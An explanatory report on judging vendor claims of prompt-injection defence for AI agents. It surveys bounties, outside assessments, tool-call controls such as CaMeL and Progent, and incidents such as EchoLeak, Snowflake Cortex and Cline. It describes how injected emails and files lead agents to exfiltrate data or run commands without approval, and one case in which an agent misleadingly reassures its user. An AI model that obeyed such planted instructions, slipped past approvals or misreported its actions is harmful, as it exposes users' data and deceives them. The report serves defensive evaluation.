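Government institutes have helped build several of these tests. CAISI, part of NIST, ran the early agent-hijacking experiment on repeated attempts. Staff from CAISI and the UK institute co-wrote the paper on the indirect-injection contest, and both institutes helped build the benchmark in the first two rows of the table. Their involvement is a good reason to take the design seriously, but doing well on these tests doesn't mean a model has passed an official inspection.

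A *bug bounty* pays outsiders who report flaws in a product. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week bounty for indirect injections against production agent harnesses. Gray Swan organised it, and Reflection and other developers sponsored it. Because the targets are in real use, the bounty should be more realistic than a contest with simulated tools. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but as a sponsor it has an interest in promoting the bounty.

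Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a live bounty, but the one for Opus 5 wasn't ready when the company published its card.

A successful bounty report proves that an attack works on the real product, but it doesn't give a success rate unless the organiser counts the failed attempts, which most people have no reason to report. If a vendor says nobody has claimed its bounty, a buyer needs to know how much it offered and how many people tried. A prize of $500 won't attract many people who could sell a working attack for more.

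### Who chose the scope, paid and could publish

Outside testers can still depend on the companies they test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios for the indirect-injection contest, developers paid for part of it, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's model came first, and a model from Google, which has no authors on the paper, came last.

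There is no sign that the sponsors biased the result. Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking, and code checked most of the harmful actions. Meta has more authors on the paper than any other outside organisation, yet its model wasn't among the leaders. It is harder to rule out that the sponsors influenced the choice of scenarios. Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that those scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training.

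Gray Swan ran the contest, helped to build the benchmark and supplied Shade, the attacking program used in two of Anthropic's other tests. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan trains Shade partly on techniques from its contests. This improves Shade's attacks, but because Gray Swan contributed to three of the four Opus 5 tests, those three may miss the same kinds of attack. Developers also receive the attacks on their own models, so some of their later improvement on Gray Swan's tests may come from learning the style of its contestants.

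The Fable 5.1 card shows why it matters who judges the results. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking, a different problem from injection. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted work and that the other ten involved requests that looked harmless on their own. Four of those ten led to a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic's reasoning is believable, and it deserves credit for publishing the testers' count. But Anthropic made the final decision about its own model, and the same evidence would have looked worse if the testers had written the summary.

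A company that publishes bad results also takes a commercial risk. VentureBeat put Anthropic's 31% browser figure in a headline, but Google had not published one. That gap doesn't mean Gemini is safe. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells assessments of AI vendors, claims successful attacks on a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor also says no other known benchmark has managed this, which, if true, is a point in Google's favour. Buyers who want more developers to publish should mark down missing figures at least as heavily as poor ones.

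### Three jobs for an outside assessor

A vendor can truthfully say "outside experts tested our product" about very different kinds of work. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. It deals with extreme risks such as biological weapons, but the distinctions also apply to prompt injection.

*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own tests. For Dana's vendor, an assessor could rerun the attacks behind its published rate, or check whether the sample of ordinary emails was varied enough to reveal false alarms. The Forum notes that rerunning a test can expose errors in the original. But the assessor needs almost the same version of the system and a full record of the procedure.

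*Robustness* means testing the claim with methods the assessor chooses. The assessor could ignore the vendor's list of goals and look for any way to make the assistant do harm. Of the three, this tests resistance best, because the vendor can't prepare for a known list. The result depends heavily on the assessor's skill, as the entrant with the template showed.

*Supplementation* means providing skills or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a specialist might write attacks in Telugu for a vendor whose team reads only English. This work can make the product safer, but the Frontier Model Forum says it is less about evaluating safety claims, so it isn't independent evidence that such a claim is true.

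The Forum represents the companies that would hire these assessors. It lists independent judgment, confidentiality and limited access to sensitive information among the things that make an assessment effective, but not a right for the assessor to publish. That right is important for a public claim of top-tier defence because, without it, a vendor could commission three assessments and advertise only the best one.

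### What an engagement report should disclose

The description of Trajectory Labs' work includes the hours spent (about 74), the number of requests (more than 6,500), the number of possible breaks and the reasons for rejecting them. A second company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts, but there is much less detail about what its testers tried.

Suppose the outside team in the rewritten claim for Dana's assistant had published a report. With invented details, its summary might read:

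> The vendor paid us a fixed fee and could correct factual errors, but couldn't stop publication. Four of us spent 320 hours in September attacking version 4.2 at its default settings, with mail reading, file search and sending turned on. We had the design document but no access to the code. We chose 40 of the 60 goals and the vendor chose 20. We made up to 200 attempts at each, and could see whether a guardrail had blocked an email. We counted five goals as reached. The vendor disputes two, because the user had approved the attachment. The vendor later changed the mail filter, and we repeated the successful attacks but didn't look for new ones.

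This summary would show a buyer that the vendor advertised that attacks achieved three of 60 goals (5%), while the testers counted five (8.3%). The buyer could then decide whether an approval that Dana clicked without reading should count as a defence. The report should also give separate totals for the two lists of goals, because if all five successes were among the 40 goals that the testers chose, the success rate on those goals would be 12.5%.

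Nobody has yet written new attacks against the changed mail filter in the version on sale, so the last sentence of the summary matters most for that version.

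## Controls that limit what a misled agent can do

Suppose the white paragraph in the supplier's email gets past every check, and the main model proposes to find the payroll file and email it to a stranger. Whether Dana's company loses the file then depends on the program that carries out the model's tool calls. A deterministic control in that program can stop the email however persuasive the paragraph was, because it only has to recognise the forbidden action, not the attack. Controls like this support the containment part of the tier claim.

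### Limits on tools, recipients and connections

*Least privilege*, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. Dana's morning summary requires reading mail but not searching for payroll or sending anything, so the company could run it with the mail-reading tool alone. The theft would then fail when the agent first proposed a search.

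Deciding whose permissions should count is harder. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise that an agent shouldn't be able to open a record if the person it acts for can't open it through the normal application. This would keep payroll away from most employees' assistants, but Dana works in accounts and may well have access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

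A *default-deny* policy turns that distinction into rules. The program blocks every call that isn't on a list. For a job that chases unpaid invoices, the list might let the assistant read new mail, search the invoices folder, and send mail to addresses inside the company. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider default-deny at the tool call the most critical pattern for agent security. They suggest running it with Cedar or Open Policy Agent, programs that evaluate written rules.

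Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor whose talk Poireault covered, said that allow-lists had made some attacks easier because the commands the agent needed were already approved.

An agent can leak data without sending mail, just by requesting a web page whose address contains that data, so some products restrict where it can connect. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes two such restrictions that had gaps. Claude's page-fetching tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it also followed links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since removed the exception. Claude Cowork allowed connections only to listed sites, but Anthropic's own service was on the list, and PromptArmor got the agent to upload files there to an account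 that an attacker could control. Both attacks used connections that the restrictions allowed, so neither had to bypass the code that enforced them.

A stricter allowlist makes an agent less useful. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that an agent restricted to a tight allowlist can't research, browse or call new services, and that somebody has to update the list for every new integration.

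### Approval by a person

Code can also hold an action until a person approves it. Dana's pipeline does this for outside attachments, and the rewritten containment claim, that no attachment left the company in 500 attempts, relied on this control. If the testers clicked "no" every time, though, that result would be good evidence that the code works but wouldn't show how Dana would respond to the same requests.

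According to Willison, Anthropic tested how people handle such requests by giving 1,053 paid testers sessions in which one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that its auto mode, in which a classifier makes the decision, would have blocked 89% of those commands. The result favours Anthropic's product, and paid testers have less to lose than Dana. But even if she refused four times as often as they did, she would approve nearly half of the dangerous requests.

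Approval works better when requests are rare and specific. McKerchar recommends letting safe, frequent actions through automatically and asking only about rare, irreversible ones. He also wants the approval to be cryptographic, with a fingerprint or passkey tied to one request, so that the agent can't simulate the click or reuse an old approval. That would prove that Dana approved sending this attachment to this address, but not that she had read the address.

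### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A company can also limit which abilities an agent combines. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send data out. An attacker who can reach an agent with all three can tell it what to steal and where to send it. Dana's assistant has all three, and removing any one would prevent this particular theft.

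Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) made this into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act autonomously, and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's version because it includes actions, such as deleting a file, that do damage without sending anything to the attacker.

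Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and its example suggests three options for Dana. Her assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which would exclude the new suppliers she wants it to handle. It could work without private data, but then it couldn't read her inbox. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. Only the last option is practical for a mail assistant, and it depends on Dana's attention whenever the recipient isn't already trusted. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail because the user blindly confirms a warning.

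Fogel called both ideas helpful but not complete defences, because research had already shown attacks that worked with only two of the properties present. Poireault's account of the talk doesn't identify those attacks, but an assistant that reads strangers' mail and private files, and can't send anything, could still falsely tell Dana that a supplier has a new bank account. She would then pay the attacker herself. Meta counts misinformation in the agent's answer among the lower-consequence outcomes, which is reasonable if the agent is summarising a newsletter, but an accounts department could lose money by acting on a false answer.

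### CaMeL, step by step

All of these limits apply to an action as a whole, whatever led to it. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, also tracks where each piece of data in the action came from. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model to plan and a separate one to read untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design and admits he likes it partly because it extends his own.

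Suppose Dana asks her assistant to find the total and the reply address in the supplier's latest email and send a confirmation.

1. A planning model reads her request, but no mail, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="supplier")
total   = ask_reader("What is the invoice total?", email)
address = ask_reader("What is the reply address?", email)
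send_mail(to=address, body="We will pay " + total)
```

2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the total and the address. The white paragraph may fool it into returning the attacker's address. But the paragraph can't make it search for payroll, because it can't search for anything.
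4. The interpreter tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, describes the tags as a record of where a value came from and who may read it. Since the address came from the email, it inherits the email's tag as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it. Here it would find that the recipient's address came from a stranger, and could ask Dana to approve it.

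The last two steps fix a flaw in Willison's original idea. With two separate models and no tags, the program would have sent its confirmation to whatever address the reading model returned.

### What CaMeL guarantees, and at what cost

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the agent is guaranteed to follow only a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Text from outside can determine which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but can't add a new one. The system also enforces its security policy on every tool call. Dana's request for a confirmation doesn't include a payroll search, so no email can make the agent run one.

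The guarantee holds only if Dana's request is safe, the policies are right, and the interpreter tracks data correctly. Her request isn't safe if she pastes in a stranger's text. The "other trusted information" includes the tools' descriptions, so a malicious description could still influence the plan. That is a large exception for a vendor that also claims protection against tool injection. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether what Dana reads is true, so a false total in the email could appear in her summary without breaking any rule.

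CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind they set out to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who quote these figures, add that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a larger loss in an independent test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share it completed. That paper presents a competing system, and banking is only one of AgentDojo's four settings. Still, a buyer should ask whether a vendor measured its completion rate with the policies on.

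CaMeL does much less without its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that falsify data instead of giving instructions, such as text that misleads the reading model about where one item ends and the next begins. They succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% against CaMeL's two-model design alone. Adding the normal policies reduced this only to 23.1%. A strict version, which also tracks how data influences the program's decisions, reduced it to zero. The researchers extended the policies for the test and warn that writing complete ones is much harder in real settings.

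Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never executes the change, so CaMeL never tags the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. A stranger would have trouble getting such code into the program, because the planning model writes it from Dana's request alone. The gap is therefore a stronger objection to any claim that CaMeL is provably secure than to its use in practice. CaMeL's developers have called formal proof a crucial direction for further work.

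### When one agent hands work to another

Dana's vendor promises protection on every agent dispatch, but CaMeL's guarantee can fail there. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies. The user asked it to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarising job applicants. One sub-agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. Another sent messages.

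The agent in charge and the database agent both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge copied the summary into the messaging agent's task, which the messaging agent treats as a request from a trusted user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outsider. A policy on outgoing mail might not have helped, because the summary had lost its tags by the time it reached the messaging agent.

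The team, which includes one of CaMeL's original developers, fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The team had already built a working attack on the flaw, so the 0.2% rate doesn't mean the flaw is trivial. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

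### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a default-deny policy between the agent and its tools. A language model writes the policy's rules from the user's request before the agent has read any outside text. If Dana asks for a summary of her new messages, the rules might permit reading mail and nothing else. Ordinary code then checks the tool name and arguments in each call against the rules.

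An agent often learns what it needs only as it works, so the language model can propose new rules after each tool result. By then it may have read an injection. Progent therefore has a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compare the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ permits, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

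which means that the new rules permit nothing the old ones didn't. Any expansion needs approval. The guarantee is that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, provided the user's request was harmless and the attacker controls only the data that tools return. It doesn't guarantee that the first set of rules was narrow enough or that the approver was right.

Progent's well-known result, a fall in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, comes from a setting in which it approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to simulate a careless user. This is a commendably hard test, but the guarantee about expansions played no part in the result. The low rate came from the language model's rules and the code that enforced them. Even without updates, the initial rules reduced attack success to 2.5%.

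Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules. The reviewer in that test had strong security awareness, would never grant unrestricted access to a payment tool, and would reject a malicious address. Most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers were not this careful. However, only 6% of Progent's updates needed approval, so its users would have fewer requests to review and less reason to tire of them.

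*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment, notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Progent also can't stop an attacker who works within those policies. Shi and colleagues excluded two of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo's travel tasks, in which the attacker tricks the agent into choosing a different legitimate hotel, because the user wanted to book a hotel.

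### Tasks that take their instructions from an email

Some useful jobs require the agent to obey outside text. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email lists. At first the rules permit only a search for that email. The list requires reading other mail and posting a summary to Slack, so Progent requests approval to expand the rules. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which may trigger another request. Both requests come from text that a tool returned, and only the approver can tell them apart.

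CaMeL has the same difficulty, because its planning model can't plan for a list it isn't allowed to read. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem with such defences. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each step, which leads back to approval fatigue. Open-ended requests like this were also the easiest to attack in Ma and colleagues' tests of an undefended agent.

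A vendor can avoid some risks by not offering the tasks that create them. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". An assistant built this way may be much safer, but the vendor should say which tasks the assistant can no longer do.

### An adaptive test of a control outside the model

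The guardrails in earlier sections also had excellent scores until people who knew how they worked attacked them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that controls outside the model had not yet faced a comparable test. Progent's developers had tried three adaptive attacks, which raised attack success only slightly, but nobody had run a standard, independent test across these systems.

In one proposed test, the attacker knows the policy that restricts the agent and tries to defeat it by searching automatically for effective wording, disguising where data came from, persuading people to approve bad actions, and looking for leaks in the rules. The testers report attack success, completed tasks, the number of approval requests, and the extra computation required.

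Their first run covered a small part of this. They tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model that also wrote the rules. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten text that presented the malicious action as a routine step, in the hope that the model would add it to the rules. They ran everything three times and averaged the results.

| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | User tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
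|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the standard attack. The adaptive result is weaker evidence because the adaptive attack did worse on average than the fixed one, which suggests the attacker was poor. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the text sound harmless also made the agent less likely to obey it. The number of cases is also small. With eight user tasks per setting, Slack has 40 cases, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% amounts to about three fewer successes per run. Repeating the same cases with the model's randomness turned down adds little independent evidence.

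In the office setting, where no attack had worked even without a defence, Progent halved the number of completed tasks. Defended runs also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found little or no loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so the weak model probably wrote poor rules.

Nobody yet knows how Progent would do against an automated search with access to the model's internals, or against an attack that uses only permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues list both as open questions, along with stronger models and the same test for CaMeL. They conclude that their result is consistent with controls outside the model being harder to beat than detectors, but does not establish it.

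### Adoption by late 2026

Few buyers could have chosen a product with these designs in 2026. McKerchar, writing some time after April, checked Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, and found that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the two-model idea behind it. But Narisetty and colleagues mention a "deployed form" of FIDES, a related system that labels data by source, so the idea may be in use somewhere less prominent.

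Products have adopted simpler controls instead. Many harnesses include a sandbox, which restricts the files and connections an agent can reach, but McKerchar notes that users often have to turn it on. Willison praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for not relying on an AI system that an attacker could also fool, but that mode is also optional. In August, by contrast, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses a classifier, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans.

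## Incidents and attacks seen in deployed systems

A vendor can also cite its security record. If thousands of companies have used an assistant for a year and none has reported a stolen file, that might seem like better evidence than any test score, because the attackers were real and nobody selected them for a test. Public evidence about deployed products comes mainly from flaws found by outside researchers, a few confirmed attacks, and counts of injections on the open web.

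### EchoLeak and Copilot's three safeguards

The closest real case to Dana's is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's account. The attack required no clicks, but the victim had to later ask Copilot a question that led it to fetch the email along with internal documents.

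Copilot had three safeguards on this path. A classifier scanned incoming text for injections, but the attacker's email passed because it read like a normal request to a colleague. An output filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, because a link's address can carry stolen data, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link. A browser rule blocked connections to unapproved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, so the data could leave through that service. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, and the victim would have noticed at most a broken image.

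Resistance failed at the classifier, and containment failed at the link filter and the browser rule. The case also shows another weakness in multiplying the layers' miss rates. The result applies only to an attack picked at random, and Aim's researchers didn't pick theirs that way. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that they spent about three months working out how Copilot was built and then found a way past each safeguard.

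Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May, and finished the repair on its own servers before Aim published in June. Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, put the total at five months, which he called very high for a flaw like this. He thought one reason was that this kind of flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft.

Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw hadn't affected customers. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default settings had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It also lists exploitation as "none", a judgment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered three days after disclosure. This is good evidence that there was no large campaign, but weaker evidence that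 nobody ever used the flaw, because victims would have noticed little and customers couldn't search Microsoft's servers themselves.

### Snowflake Cortex and the skipped approval

Snowflake, a company that hosts other companies' databases, released a coding agent called Cortex Code on 2 February 2026. Three days later, the security company PromptArmor reported that a stranger could take it over. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes two safeguards. The user had to approve any command that wasn't on a list of safe ones, and an optional sandbox limited what commands could reach.

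PromptArmor hid an instruction in an open-source project and asked the agent for help with that project. The code that decided whether a command needed approval didn't inspect one kind of nested command, so a dangerous command ran without the user's approval. The agent was also supposed to get approval before running a command outside the sandbox, but that safeguard depended on the same code, so the user never saw the request. PromptArmor's test program then used the victim's saved login to copy and delete the databases.

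In this incident, a gap in the defences' coverage led to a failure to contain the attack. Snowflake also sells guardrails that look for injections, but customers have to switch them on, according to Adversa AI's *Snowflake Cortex Agent Security Risks*. A vendor in that position could truthfully advertise injection detection even if many of its customers were running without it.

In one run, a sub-agent handed work to another sub-agent, which ran the malicious command. Some details were lost in reporting back to the main agent, which then told the user that it had found a malicious command and advised against running it. This would have reassured the user even though the databases might already have been gone. Dana's pipeline also doesn't check reports from sub-agents.

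Snowflake confirmed the flaw on 12 February and released a fix on 28 February, 23 days after the report. PromptArmor describes a demonstration and names no victims. The attack worked about half the time, which makes a fix harder to verify. Even if the fix did nothing, a single replay of the attack would fail about 50% of the time, and five replays would all fail about 3% of the time.

Snowflake has since said that it may let PromptArmor test some features before release, starting with a new sandbox for the same agent. PromptArmor will report its findings privately, so buyers won't see any figures unless Snowflake publishes them.

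### Cline and an attack that reached users

Cline makes a coding agent that developers install on their own machines. In December 2025, the company set up a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort bug reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that this agent could read Cline's source code but not change it. However, it could run commands, and it shared temporary storage with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker who planted files in that storage could make the nightly job run them and then steal its access tokens, which are passwords for programs.

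Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't act until 9 February, when Khan made it public in *Clinejection* (2026). The company then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but somebody deleted the wrong one. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of 4,000 downloads. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token, so prompt injection is the likely but unproven route.

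Rizwan describes the effect on users as low, since OpenClaw is legitimate software, the rest of the package was unchanged and nobody took user data. That is a fair account of the damage, but it is little evidence that Cline's defences were good, because the attacker could have published something much worse with the same token.

Containment failed because the sorting agent's limits did not isolate it, and upkeep failed because the report went unanswered and the repair was botched. A claim of top-tier defence for Cline's product might not have covered these failures, because the vulnerable agent was an internal tool. Dana's company could reasonably ask its vendor whether the claim covers the systems that build and publish the assistant.

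### Manus and a late warning

A fourth case, also from 2026, involves Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. Manus had a check that detected instructions hidden in an email and warned the user. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs wrote an instruction in an unusual encoding. The agent decoded the text and ran it as code on its server before the warning arrived. The code was a harmless test, and Manus has since fixed the flaw.

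The check ran and reached the right verdict, but too late to stop anything. If Manus published a count of the attacks it detects, it could include this one as a success. A promise to check every action is therefore worth much less unless the vendor also says that each action waits for the verdict.

Researchers keep finding ways to break AI agents. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that did so in different ways within ten days in July 2026.

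### How Google counted injections on the web

These cases don't show how often real attackers attempt prompt injection. Google found the 32% rise in malicious injections mentioned earlier, from November 2025 to February 2026, by searching Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. A program first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified the purpose of each suspicious passage and checked whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

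The filtering was necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless, many of them from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Among the genuine injections, Google found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. One site was set up to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number were designed to steal data, and some to delete every file on the user's machine, but these were mostly crude experiments by individual site owners.

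Google published the 32% figure without the counts behind it, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive's monthly copies also differ in size, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for that. The figure supports Google's modest conclusion that interest is growing, but it isn't a reliable growth rate for attacks.

The finding of low sophistication is also less informative than it looks, because a search for popular phrases will mostly find attackers who use them. It would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like office correspondence. Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon wordings. Its web archive also leaves out most social media and contains no private mail, which matters most to Dana. The study counted the injections people had placed, not how many agents read or obeyed them.

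Later evidence is thinner. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found injection tools for sale by subscription on closed criminal forums. The sellers seem to expect customers, but their advertisements don't prove that the tools work. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had also sent injections, as a measure against abuse. Its prompts sought local data and the AI agents' operating instructions, and the company said it would stop sending them.

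### What an absence of incidents shows

Suppose Dana's vendor has had no reported theft in a year. A theft enters the record only if somebody attempts it, the attempt works, someone notices, and someone reports it. If there are $n$ independent attempts, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $d$ the chance that anyone notices a success, and $r$ the chance that they report it, then the probability of a clean record is

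$$(1 - p\,d\,r)^n.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 200 serious attempts in the year, and that people notice one theft in ten and report one in five of those. A weak product that lets through 5% of attempts would lose about ten files and have an 82% chance of a clean record. A product that lets through a tenth as many would lose about one file and have a 98% chance. If Dana's company had thought the two products equally likely beforehand, the clean record should raise its confidence that it had bought the stronger one from 50% to only about 54%.

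If every theft were noticed and reported, the stronger product would have a clean year 37% of the time and the weaker one about 0.004% of the time, so a clean year would be close to proof that a product was the stronger one. The value of a clean record therefore depends almost entirely on how reliably people notice and report thefts.

They probably aren't very good at noticing. Check Point's technical director described to Clubic a case in which attackers used a hidden message to persuade an agent to stop logging their traffic, then later sent another asking it to go back to normal. An attacker can also plant a false instruction in an agent's memory. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes specialists who warn that the effects may appear only weeks later, with no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find. One of them adds that, so far, mostly researchers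 have demonstrated this technique.

In Cline's case, somebody may have been probing the flaw before the public knew of it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test bug reports on 31 January, nine days before Khan published, from an account it attributes to the attacker. In an update reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan said he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository.

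Reporting is patchy too. A company that loses personal data may have to notify a regulator, depending on where it is, but the public may still not learn that an injection caused the loss. Even well-documented flaws can be hard to count. Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak is titled "Information Disclosure Vulnerability" and describes an "Ai command injection". The Snowflake entry, Tenable's *CVE-2026-6442* (2026), describes "improper validation of bash commands". Neither description uses the phrase "prompt injection", so a search for it could miss both.

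The number of attempts may also have been low for reasons unrelated to defence. Google suggests that attackers used to consider indirect injection exotic and difficult, and that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Attackers who can get the same data with a stolen password have no need for injection. There were also few worthwhile targets. In June 2025, Gruss told Goldman that most organisations were only experimenting with agents. A lack of incidents in that period may therefore be weak evidence that a product is secure now that it has access to thousands of inboxes.

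The low count may partly reflect good defence. OWASP attributes it to teams' efforts against injection and, in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, adds that it understates a risk that mature teams already spend resources to hold off. ReversingLabs quotes Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, making a similar point. It would be unfair to attribute every year with few incidents to luck, especially for a vendor that spends heavily on security.

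OWASP's explanation concerns the whole industry, but a buyer has to judge one vendor. The vendor could check its logs to see whether the explanation holds for its own product. If the product is holding off serious attacks, the logs should contain many that failed. If they contain almost none, then either few people attacked the product or its guardrails didn't recognise the attacks.

### Operational figures a vendor could publish

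The volume of text screened is the easiest figure to produce and to inflate. The total in a claim such as "We blocked two million injections" could include harmless text such as security newsletters, and Google's first search also turned up harmless pages. It could also count small variations of one attack separately, a problem Help Net Security found in large collections of test attacks. A useful report would give the number of items screened, the number flagged, the share of flags in a random sample that people confirmed, and the number of distinct attacks.

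A vendor should also publish the number of confirmed attacks that got past a guardrail and, separately, the number that reached their goal. The count should include attacks reported by outsiders, such as through a bug bounty. The vendor also has to search for missed attacks itself, for example by having people read a random sample of the emails that its filter passed, with the customer's permission. If reviewers read 3,000 such emails and found no attack, the true share could still be as high as about 0.1%, which could mean ten missed attacks a day for a company that receives 10,000 emails daily. Such a review would still be much better evidence than the absence of complaints.

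Time to detect should be measured from the first successful attack to when the vendor learned of it, and the vendor should disclose who noticed the attack. Outside researchers found the flaw in all four cases above. That isn't a fair sample, because flaws that vendors find and fix themselves may never become public, which is a good reason for vendors to publish them.

Time to repair depends on which events mark its start and end. GCVE distinguishes between time measured from discovery, from the report to the vendor, and from public disclosure. These measures give very different results for the three cases with published timelines.

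| Case | Report to first repair | Report to complete repair | Public disclosure to complete repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | About 3 months | 4 to 5 months | Repaired before disclosure |
| Snowflake Cortex | 23 days | 23 days | Repaired 16 days before disclosure |
| Cline | 39 days | 47 days | 8 days |

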